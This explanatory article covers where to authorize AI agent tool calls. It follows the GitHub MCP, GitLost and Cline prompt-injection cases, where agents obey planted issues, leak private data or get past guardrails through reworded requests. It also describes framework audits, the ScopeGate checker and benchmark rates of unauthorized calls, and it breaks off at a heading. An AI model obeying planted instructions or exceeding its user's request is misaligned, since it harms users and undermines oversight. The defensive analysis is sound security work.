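# Where to authorize an AI agent's actions: the model, the client or the tool server

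## The parties to a tool call and what each one knows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so to read a file, send an email or move money, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that another program carries out. Authorization means deciding whether a particular call may go ahead. This is difficult with agents because several programs handle every call and none of them has all the relevant information.

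Suppose an employee of an online shop types "refund order 1182" into an assistant. The model reads the conversation and proposes tool calls, perhaps one to fetch the customer's support ticket and then one to issue the refund. The client is the application that runs the model, holds its credentials and sends its calls. The tool server is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. It relies on an upstream service, here the shop's payment system, which holds the order record and moves the money. Results return by the same route to the conversation, where the model reads them before choosing its next step. The model therefore reads what the customer wrote in the ticket alongside what the employee typed.

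The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for communication between client and tool server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Anthropic introduced it in 2024. The current revision is dated 2026-07-28. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The client asks a server for its list of tools and receives a name, description and argument schema for each. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends them in a `tools/call` request. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes tools as "model-controlled", which means the model may invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation. The page recommends that a human always be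 able to deny a call, but does not require any particular way of asking.

MCP's documents divide the client into a "host", the application itself, and a connector for each server, called a "client". This division makes little difference to who can authorize a call; where the conversation is kept matters more. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy, handles the user's authorization decisions and keeps the full history. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it also means that the server issuing the refund has no access to the conversation that explains why it was requested. The server also cannot rely on earlier requests over the same connection, because each request in the current revision stands alone. The release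 notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) describe a single trace that follows a call from the host application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls downstream, but logs can only connect these steps after the refund has been issued.

### Identity, tokens and timing

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. People often confuse the two, and the gap between them is wide for agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential identifying a running program proves that a trusted process is making the request but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. The shop's payment system might be able to verify that a request comes from the support assistant on behalf of this employee, but not that the employee wanted it.

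MCP uses parts of OAuth, a general standard for giving one application limited access to something that another one holds, for authorization over the web. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, defines four roles. A resource owner, often a person, can grant access. A client requests access. An authorization server obtains the owner's approval and issues an access token, a credential that lets its holder make certain requests for a limited time. A resource server accepts the token and answers the requests. In MCP, the tool server acts as the resource server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page.

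Most access tokens in use are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Two restrictions limit their use. The scope is a named permission, such as `channels:read`, that tells the server what kind of access the token grants. The audience is the server for which the authorization server issued the token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* explains that a token needs an audience as well as a scope because otherwise a server that receives it could use it at other services. An MCP tool server must accept only tokens issued for it. In the shop, the client might hold a token with the scope `refunds:write` and the refund server as its audience.

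In OAuth, according to Hardt and colleagues, the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a new token. If the token represents the authorized access, the resource server just has to validate it. They present this as a simplification, and it is one for distributed systems, which would otherwise have to keep every server's policies in sync or call a central policy server on each request. But when an agent handles a refund, the authorization server may have decided at nine in the morning that the employee could issue refunds, two hours before the customer's ticket arrived.

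OAuth allows a tool server to check more than a token's scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the MCP server as enforcing both those scopes and its own local policy. But an ordinary token contains little information that such a policy could use. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope like `files.read` omits the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents and any limit on the number of uses. Similarly, `refunds:write` doesn't specify an order, amount or account. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can help by attaching details of a particular transaction. In their view, though, the hard part is translating a task in plain English into something a server can check, which no token format does.

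Any check has a decision point, which applies the rules and returns "allow" or "deny", and an enforcement point, which lets the call through or stops it. The two may be in different programs. For example, a gateway can enforce the decisions of a separate policy engine that it queries about each call. A person can also make the decision, as when the client shows an employee a dialog box before a refund and sends it only if the employee approves.

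Surapani and colleagues regard the model roughly as a decision point with no enforcement point behind it, which can only give advice. They grant that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions. But that compliance is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. They conclude that a model's output should go into an authorization check as evidence and should never count as the check.

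### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Programs misused valid authority long before there were AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the language, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave it a permission called a home files license, which let it write to any file in SYSX. The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files license, and the debugging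 output replaced the billing records.

The line of code at fault is surprisingly hard to find. Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added to the directory. The code was correct until the staff added the license.

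According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not specify which one it meant to use for each file. This made it a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. Tymshare tried a new system call that let a program switch between its two sources of authority, or "hats". Under the user's hat, the request to open BILL would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. By then, the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

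Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler would write to each file using the capability it had received for that purpose, and would never use its own license to open a file by name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, so the attack could not begin. Each request would carry exactly the authority the requester had. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

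Most tool calls still pass authority separately from data. A call to a refund tool, for example, passes an order number, an amount and an account number as plain data, while the token carries the authority. The Model Context Protocol guidance on tool design explicitly applies this separation to identifiers that a server hands out, such as a shopping basket number. On a server that authenticates its callers, such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization against it on every call.

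In a capability design, the client would instead pass along only the right to refund up to $40 on order 1182 to the account that paid, so a larger refund or a different recipient would be impossible. But someone has to derive that right from the words "refund order 1182", which don't include the amount or the account.

### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows that line as an instruction, although the recruiter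 supplied the CV as data.

The title refers to an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack with queries that never let the database interpret the user's text as an instruction. Language models offer no such separation, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prefer some text over other text, or mark the untrusted parts, but neither measure makes the separation inherent to the model. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that the risk, unlike that of the classical confused deputy, may never go away completely. To limit the damage, designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools, and build fixed safeguards outside the model.

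Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the perspective of access control. They argue that an injection's severity depends on how much authority is available when it succeeds, and hardly at all on how clever the text is. They also note two differences from Hardy's case. Tymshare's compiler received an explicit file name, whereas an agent receives the hostile request inside an email or document. What the agent does next depends on a model whose behaviour varies with its prompt.

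Tymshare's user ran the compiler, so the operating system could have checked the request against that user's rights, but the author of a support ticket has not run anything. The refund call carries none of the author's credentials, and the assistant cannot switch to the author's authority unless the client tracks provenance, meaning who wrote what. David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. In the shop, an assistant that has read the ticket could then do only what the customer can do, and customers cannot issue refunds. The rule would stop the attack, but it would also block the refund that the employee asked for. A support desk needs a rule that preserves the authority of the employee's request without giving any to the ticket.

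### Two bad refunds

Now suppose the ticket for order 1182, for which the customer paid $40, contains planted text. The employee is entitled to issue refunds and has asked for this one. The client's token is valid and has the right scope and audience. The planted text succeeds in manipulating the model, which proposes one of two calls. Call A would refund $90 to a stranger's account, and call B would refund $90 to the customer's own account, leaving the customer $50 ahead.

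| Party | What it has to go on | Call A: $90 to a stranger | Call B: $90 to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The request, the ticket and any records it has fetched | The account number is in the ticket and not in the request, but the model may follow the ticket anyway | The same goes for the $90 |
| Client | The whole conversation, including which text came from the employee and which from a tool; the token | Can trace the account number to the ticket; cannot tell whose account it is without a lookup | Can trace the $90 to the ticket; cannot tell that the price was $40 without a lookup |
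| Tool server | The tool's name, the arguments and the token | The token is in order; the account is only a number unless the server looks up the order | The token is in order; $90 is an unremarkable refund |
| Upstream service | The order record, with the $40 payment and the account that made it | Amount and account both conflict with the record | The account matches; the amount is too high |

The payment system could stop both calls with a rule that no refund may exceed the payment or go anywhere but the paying account. It wouldn't need the conversation to enforce this, and a shop that can work within such a rule should have one. But many shops pay compensation on top of the price when something goes wrong. Their payment systems would have to allow some $90 refunds, and call B would look like one from a generous employee. A rule about recipients alone would stop call A but not call B. If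 the planted text had asked for a full refund on some other order, to the customer who placed it, the call would have been consistent with every record, and only the conversation would have shown that no employee wanted it.

The client has the opposite weakness. It can establish that the account number in call A came from the ticket, but it cannot tell whose account it is without looking that up or asking someone. A value's source is evidence about whether to trust it, and an account number taken from a ticket is suspicious, but customers do write in to say that they have closed an old account and would like the money sent to a new one.

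### Six places to put the check

Surapani and colleagues survey 89 sources, covering work up to mid-2026, and compare six places where an enforcement point could sit. The six apply to the shop as follows.

| Placement | Where that is in the shop | What the check can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | In the client | Tool name, schema, arguments | A call that takes another route never meets it |
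| Guard in the agent's runtime | In the client | The task, its steps, any sub-agents | Works only within one framework |
| Wrapper around a tool | Between client and tool server | The tool and its arguments | Blind to hidden side effects |
| Tool server or gateway | At the tool server, or just in front of it | The endpoint, the object, the token's contents | May not know the task, or that untrusted text influenced the call |
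| Sandbox or operating system | On the machine that runs the software | Files, network, processes | Controls effects on the machine, not the application's own rules |
| Check at the service itself | In the payment system | The resource and the operation | Often sees only who holds the credential |

They conclude from this that moving a check away from the model and toward the resource generally makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task and what the user wanted. If a second program on the employee's computer can reach the payment system directly, a guard in the client can't check that program's calls. A check in the payment system still can, because every refund must pass through it. They recommend a filter near the model, checks on arguments and resources further along, and a final check at the service.

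This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis. The entries in the comparison are the authors' judgements from the literature, in terms such as "weak" and "moderate", though they also trace one denied call through different placements. Context is richest near the model only if "context" means what the user asked for and what has influenced the model since. In the shop, the conversation is near the model, but the $40 payment and the owner of the account are also facts about the refund, and those are at the far end.

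Two kinds of system would be evidence against the trade-off. One is a client that runs right beside the model but still enforces strict rules on every call and is the only route to the tools. The other is a tool server or upstream service that can check a call against the user's wishes because an earlier party sent a trustworthy record of them. Either would suggest that the trade-off comes from how present systems pass information, and that a different design could avoid it.

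## The GitHub demonstration: a valid token and a planted issue

In May 2025 two security researchers got an agent to leak private data on GitHub through a series of calls that its user was authorized to make. GitHub stores code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug, and anyone can read its pull requests, which propose changes to the code. GitHub publishes its own MCP server, which lets an agent read and write repositories, issues and pull requests on a user's behalf.

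Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, describes a test account that owned a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private ones containing personal projects and information about the user. The researchers connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, which ran the model Claude 4 Opus. They then planted an issue on the game's repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

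The user asked the agent only to look at the game's open issues. The agent read them and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

| Step | The agent's call | Why the access check passes |
|---|---|---|
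| 1 | List the issues on the public repository | Anyone may read them |
| 2 | Read the private repositories | The token's owner may read them |
| 3 | Open a pull request on the public repository | The token's owner may write there |

An ordinary access check looks at one call at a time and checks whether the caller may perform that action on that repository. All three calls pass. The harm came from carrying data from step 2 to step 3 at a stranger's prompting, and permission to read a repository doesn't restrict what the reader does with the contents afterwards. A payment system can at least detect that a refund is going to the wrong account, but GitHub's records would look the same if the owner had decided to publish something, as programmers do when they release private code as open source.

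Invariant Labs therefore call this an architectural problem, not a flaw in the server's code, and say it affects any agent using the server, whatever the model or client. They tested only Claude Desktop, and they sell a product that addresses the problem. Still, one example is enough to show that a valid token and correct access checks don't prevent the leak. It doesn't show how often the attack would work on a given model, and Invariant Labs give no success rate.

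### What a refusal would have required

The model had enough information to refuse the issue's instructions. The user's request mentioned one public repository, and the issue came back as the result of a tool call. To refuse, the model only had to treat the issue as something to report on. Invariant Labs chose Claude 4 Opus because it was a recent model with extensive safety training, and they describe the injection that succeeded against it as relatively simple. Prompt injection in this setting often makes the extra step look like part of the job. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a payload that presents reading a sensitive file as necessary for fixing a bug properly.

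The client had access to the same conversation and could also ask the user. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Each of these calls includes the name of the repository it applies to, so a user who read the confirmation for step 2 could have noticed a private repository unrelated to the request. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that developers who check every action can avoid the attack, but they suspect many users choose "always allow". Once a user has chosen that, the client can apply the permission to any repository and has no rule for detecting when the agent departs from the task.

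The tool server acts through the user's account, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes, so everything private in the account was within reach. GitHub had useful facts that the user might have overlooked, such as who wrote the issue, whether that person had any role in the project, and which repositories were private. But neither the server nor GitHub had the user's request, or any indication that the text of the pull request came from a private repository, and GitHub would have needed both pieces of information to refuse step 3 with confidence. GitHub could search new pull requests for passages from the owner's private files, but a model can easily paraphrase them. Even an exact match wouldn't show whether the owner wanted to publish the passage.

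### Narrower tokens and one repository at a time

The simplest remedy is a token that covers only the game's repository. GitHub offers "fine-grained" tokens that a user can restrict to chosen repositories. According to a January changelog from GitHub (2026), the MCP server shows every tool to an agent with such a token, and GitHub's interface rejects the calls that the token doesn't cover. Step 2 would then fail even if the model followed the issue's instructions. For the older "classic" tokens, the server hides tools that the token's scopes don't permit. Hiding tools would have made no difference here, because a scope for reading private repositories covers all of the owner's private repositories.

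The drawback of a narrow token is that someone has to choose the repositories before the work begins. A developer tracing a bug from a private application into a public library needs access to both. Invariant Labs object to narrow tokens for this reason. GitHub's documentation for its automated agents lists an additional token with cross-repository access, for workflows that need it. Anyone who grants that token for convenience recreates the conditions of the demonstration.

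In September, GitHub (2025) announced OAuth sign-in for its hosted server, with short-lived tokens that renew automatically. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it helps less against the attack in the demonstration, where nobody stole a token and the agent used the user's token from the user's own client.

Invariant Labs' preferred remedy leaves the token's broad access in place and restricts the session. Once the agent has made a call on one repository, the rule blocks any later call that names a different repository or owner. The rule takes a few lines in Guardrails, the company's policy product, and users can apply it by routing their MCP traffic through a proxy. It would have stopped the agent at step 2. The rule needs only a record of earlier calls, so nothing has to judge whether an issue is malicious. The user could still work on a private repository in the next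 session without changing tokens.

Invariant Labs say the rule preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries", which is true of work that stays in one repository. The developer with the private application and the public library is no better off than before. The rule also blocks an agent from comparing two public repositories, where there is nothing to leak. Because it compares the repository named in one call with the one named in the next, GitHub's server would need a separate rule for searches that return results from several repositories at once.

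Enforcing a one-repository rule also requires keeping track of the session. In July, GitHub (2026) removed session storage from its server to match the new MCP revision, which has no protocol sessions. GitHub presents this as a speed gain with no downside for users, which seems right for ordinary calls. But the rule now belongs in the client, or in a proxy that keeps its own record of which calls belong to the same session.

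### What GitHub has changed

Invariant Labs wrote that GitHub could not resolve the problem with server-side patches alone. GitHub has nevertheless added several protections to the server, and some would interrupt this attack.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. The scanning barely inconveniences honest users and blocks a common way of stealing credentials. It would not have stopped the demonstration's pull request, which revealed a salary and a plan to move to South America, because neither looks like a credential.

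In a December changelog, GitHub (2025) introduced two measures against planted text. The server now removes invisible characters and hidden passages from issues and pull requests by default, but this does not remove visible instructions. The second measure, an optional lockdown mode, is much stricter. In public repositories, it withholds content written by anyone without push access (the right to change the repository's code directly). A request to read an outsider's issue returns an error, and the results omit outsiders' comments.

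Lockdown mode targets text written by outsiders, which is what the attacker used in the demonstration. It may have a gap, because the changelog's list of affected tools includes reading a single issue but not listing a repository's issues, which is where the demonstration began. A user relying on the mode should test that case. The larger drawback is that lockdown also filters out legitimate bug reports from strangers, which are a large part of why public projects have issue trackers. A maintainer who turns it on and asks for a summary of open issues will get mainly reports from colleagues.

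Lockdown's check of whose text to trust also had an authorization bug. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) records that when several users shared one server over HTTP, the server used the first user's credentials for everyone's lockdown queries.

In read-only mode, according to GitHub's guide to the server, the agent can still read issues, pull requests and code but cannot push changes. That would have prevented step 3, but the agent would still have read the private data and could have sent it out through another tool if it had one. The mode is good for reviewing code but useless for an agent whose job is to fix bugs.

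The most interesting change divides the decision between the server and the client. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how Microsoft and GitHub extended the server to label its results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. The client keeps a running label for the whole conversation. If the agent has read both untrusted and private material, a policy prevents it from posting publicly without review. In the demonstration, this policy would allow steps 1 and 2 but block step 3. It is much less restrictive than the one-repository rule, because an agent could still read across several private repositories, or several public ones, without interruption.

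The work is divided this way because GitHub's server can look up whether a repository is private, while the client has the record of what has entered the conversation. According to the code documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the server package only defines the labels, and enforcement happens elsewhere. A client that ignores the labels therefore gets no protection from them.

Few clients use the labels so far. A user has to turn them on at the server. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, enforces them only as an experimental feature, which covers selected GitHub tools and no other MCP servers. The policy will also interrupt legitimate work. If a maintainer wants the agent to answer a stranger's bug report using notes from a private repository, the maintainer will have to approve the reply, because the labels alone don't distinguish it from the attack.

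GitHub's server also can't label material that reaches the agent by another route. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and that the images included billing records. A screenshot that an agent picks up from a developer's machine has no label unless the client adds one.

Invariant Labs' claim holds up fairly well against these changes. The server can block the attack by itself, but only by withholding strangers' issues or refusing to write. If the agent needs to read strangers' issues, use private code and post in public, the client has to help block the attack.

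### An agent with nobody watching, and a real attack

The problem persists with newer models. In July 2026 Sasi Levi of the security company Noma published *GitLost*, a similar demonstration against GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue, could read other repositories in the same organisation, and could post comments. Levi planted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request.

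No user was present to request anything or approve a call, so the client lacked its best source of information. Limiting the workflow to its own repository would have left the agent with no private data to fetch. GitHub provides a setting for that, and another that hides content written by authors below a chosen trust level from the agent. But GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that the trust filter cannot prevent leaks across repositories, because the system tracks where private data goes but does not yet block it. The kiteworks article *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub updated its documentation after Levi's disclosure, and that Noma maintains the underlying design flaw remains.

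The best-documented real attack of this kind hit Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent to sort incoming issues. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan used a copy of the repository to show that text in an issue could make the agent run an attacker's code. Khan explained that an attacker could then tamper with files that the agent's workflow shared with Cline's release process and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

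Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Cline says the release contained no malicious code.

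Invariant Labs could publish every step their agent took, but the first step of the Cline attack is an inference. Khan found signs of tampering in the release process from 31 January onwards and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token.

If Khan is right about the route, the remedies for the Invariant attack would have done little to protect Cline. The agent's GitHub token already had restricted permissions, and the agent and the release process belonged to the same repository, so a one-repository rule would have blocked nothing. The danger came from the agent's ability to run commands in the same repository as a release process. Khan recommended removing that ability and letting the agent keep reading and sorting issues, but Cline removed the agent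 altogether.

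## Agent frameworks that leave the decision to the model

Companies that build their own agents usually start from a framework, a code library that sends the conversation to a model, reads the tool calls in its reply and runs them, so the framework is part of the client. The tools are often ordinary functions in the same program, and there may be no separate tool server to check a call. When a refund function calls a payment service, for example, the service receives only a request with the company's own key.

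Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined what three products for building agents do by default once a model has proposed a call. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general-purpose frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe, a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may use, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed.

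### Choosing tools and checking calls

Mellafe Zuvic calls choosing the model's tools "capability gating". Here a capability is the ability to use a tool, whereas each of Hardy's capabilities identified the file it gave access to. A developer normally chooses the tools once, when building the agent. If a support assistant needs the refund tool, the developer includes it, and the gate then allows both a $5 refund to a customer and a $5,000 refund to a stranger. Per-call authorization is a separate decision about each call that takes into account the argument values and the person the agent is working for.

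The frameworks check arguments, but mostly for their form. A schema can require the amount to be a number and the account to be a string, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check.

Mellafe Zuvic traced the path of a tool call through the frameworks' source code. LangChain turns the model's reply into a tool name and an input, looks the name up in a table and runs the tool. LangGraph does much the same. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run at certain points, but a callback's return value doesn't block the call. They can also add a human approval step, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and, if it doesn't, reports this to the model without raising a security alert. A person can approve a call only if the tool's developer wrote an approval step.

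Stripe's toolkit has two coarse controls: a list of permitted actions and a restricted key that limits which kinds of operation Stripe will accept. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic presents the three findings as design choices that leave the check to the developer. They shouldn't be read as security bugs, because each shop has its own rules about which accounts it may pay, and a general-purpose library can't have those rules built in. A developer can put the check inside the refund function. The audit covers particular versions of public code and doesn't measure how many deployed agents lack such a check. It involved no attacks on live services and didn't cover the MCP server that Stripe runs remotely, which may have its own checks.

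To confirm that the gap is real, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent connected to a mock merchant account and gave the framework a fixed model output containing a call to change the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call and the payout account changed. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. A fixed output suits a test of the framework, but it doesn't show how often a real model would produce such a call.

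### How often models propose unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic draws on a companion benchmark of 27 models. The 12 low-cost models, the kind a company might choose for a busy support desk, attempted the unauthorized action in a mean of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely between individual models. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98%, while the flagship GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagships also had high rates, so paying more for a model does not guarantee a low rate.

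These figures count attempts, because the models worked in a sandbox that blocked real effects. A trial counted against a model if the model issued the forbidden call or revealed a marker value planted for the test. An attempt becomes a breach only if the client, the tool server and the upstream service all let it through. Every trial also contained an attack, unlike most support tickets. For both reasons, the mean of 0.603 doesn't estimate the share of refunds that would be wrongly issued in practice.

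The attacks in the benchmark presented the harmful action as something the user's task required. Separate runs compared this wording with a cruder version of the same demand. The better-disguised wording raised the attack's success rate from 28% to 100% against GLM-4.7, from 3% to 46% against Mistral Large, and from 0% to 57% against Gemma 3 12B. Against Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, it lowered the rate from 24% to 4% in Spanish, and the rise in English was not statistically significant.

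The difference between the two groups is large, but the benchmark doesn't give a confidence interval for it. The paired runs use one author's attacks, all delivered in the same way, and give the model only a single turn. The figures are good evidence that some models will readily make these calls, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in any particular deployment.

### ScopeGate and the two refunds

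Mellafe Zuvic proposes a fix called ScopeGate, a decision and enforcement point between the model and the tools. It takes the proposed call, trusted context from the client and a policy written by the operator. It then decides without using a model, by running a fixed series of checks and stopping at the first failure.

Suppose the shop's policy lists the refund tool, restricts the destination to a list of known accounts and sets a $100 limit. Here is what would then happen to the two bad refunds.

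| Step | What ScopeGate checks | Call A: $90 to a stranger | Call B: $90 to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists this tool | Passes | Passes |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument has a value on its allowed list | Fails: the account isn't on the list | Passes |
| Money | The amount is a finite number from zero to the ceiling | Not reached | Passes: $90 is under $100 |
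| Idempotency | The client has supplied a key for this operation | Not reached | Passes if the key is there |
| Result | Any failure or error means "deny" | Deny | Allow |

An idempotency key identifies one intended operation, which lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate takes the key from the client's trusted context, so the model can't make one up.

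Call B passes because the policy sets the same ceiling for every refund and doesn't record that order 1182 cost $40. The ceiling also applies to each call separately, so ten $90 refunds would all pass if the client issued a new key for each one.

Whether call A fails depends on how the shop compiles its list of accounts. A list of every customer's account would allow the call if the attacker had ever bought anything, because the algorithm checks the account without comparing it to the order. A better list would contain only the account that paid for order 1182. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation. The shop could meet both requirements by having the employee select the order in ordinary software, which would look up the account before the model reads the ticket.

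But software that can look up the account can also look up the price. It could set the ceiling to $40 for this conversation, and call B would fail too. An employee who wanted to add $50 in compensation would then have to raise the ceiling outside the conversation, and an assistant working through a queue of tickets would need a new policy for each one. How strict ScopeGate can be depends on the facts in its policy, which somebody has to supply for each task.

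### ScopeGate's test results

When Mellafe Zuvic sent the attacker's payout change through ScopeGate, the authorization step denied it and the tool never ran. None of 48 prepared attacks, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and strange amounts, produced an unauthorized call. These tests exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which denied an amount if it was greater than the ceiling. The prototype accepted NaN, a special value that means "not a number", because NaN is not greater than anything. The current version requires a finite number within the range.

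In another test, a model playing the attacker made 40 attempts and received ScopeGate's reason for each denial. Twenty-nine of the attempts were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine others were malformed, and two were harmless calls that it allowed. ScopeGate also stopped three models acting as payment agents, each of which attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials.

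A check against a fixed list should reject values that aren't on the list, so the tests mainly show that the code does what its author intended. Mellafe Zuvic says they don't prove that it is impossible to bypass. There is less evidence about how the check handles legitimate calls. ScopeGate denied none of the ten in the main control, but a check that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in five would still have about a one in ten chance of getting the same result. All the tests used a policy that already contained the right accounts, and keeping that list correct is likely to be the hard part for a real shop.

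### An access rule in the prompt

A developer who doesn't want to maintain a policy might just tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with enforcing the same rule in a proxy, a program that sits between the client and its tools.

The experiment used 507 tool descriptions modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each with a label such as "payments" or "analytics". Each of the 200 tasks gave an agent with one role a request that required a tool belonging to another role. There were four types of request, with 50 tasks of each. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, and some began with a harmless step. Others claimed special authority. For example, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund.

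Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, they saw the tools for both roles, with no rule about which they could use. In the second, they saw the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

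| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The middle column matters most. The abstract links rates of 48–68% to models under explicit instructions, but those rates come from the condition with no rule, where a model that picks the most relevant tool hasn't broken one. Uppala acknowledges that the proxy's setup guarantees the zeros, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model names a hidden tool anyway.

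The written rule helped two of the models a great deal, but its effect was hard to predict. Llama, a small open model, followed it more reliably than Anthropic's Claude Haiku. When requests only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool slightly more often with the rule (58%) than without it (52%). Claims of authority were the most effective attack on Haiku, succeeding 96% of the time without the rule and 22% with it.

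The experiment probably overstates how badly prompts work, because the models had to choose a tool in every task, whereas most deployed agents can decline a request. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the written rule, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. But Haiku also completed only 19% of 140 legitimate requests in that condition, so its refusals may reflect a general reluctance to use tools more than an understanding of the rule.

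The proxy did not deny any authorized calls the models attempted, and in a local test it added a median of about 1.5 milliseconds. Qwen still completed fewer legitimate requests with the filtered tool list (49%) than with the written rule (61%), while Llama completed slightly more. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in which tools the models could see.

The proxy allows or blocks whole tools. It would stop an analytics agent from issuing refunds, which is worth doing, but the shop's support assistant is supposed to have the refund tool, so the proxy would allow both call A and call B. In Mellafe Zuvic's terms, the proxy is a capability gate, although a more reliable one than a prompt.

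### A forged notice in the agent's memory

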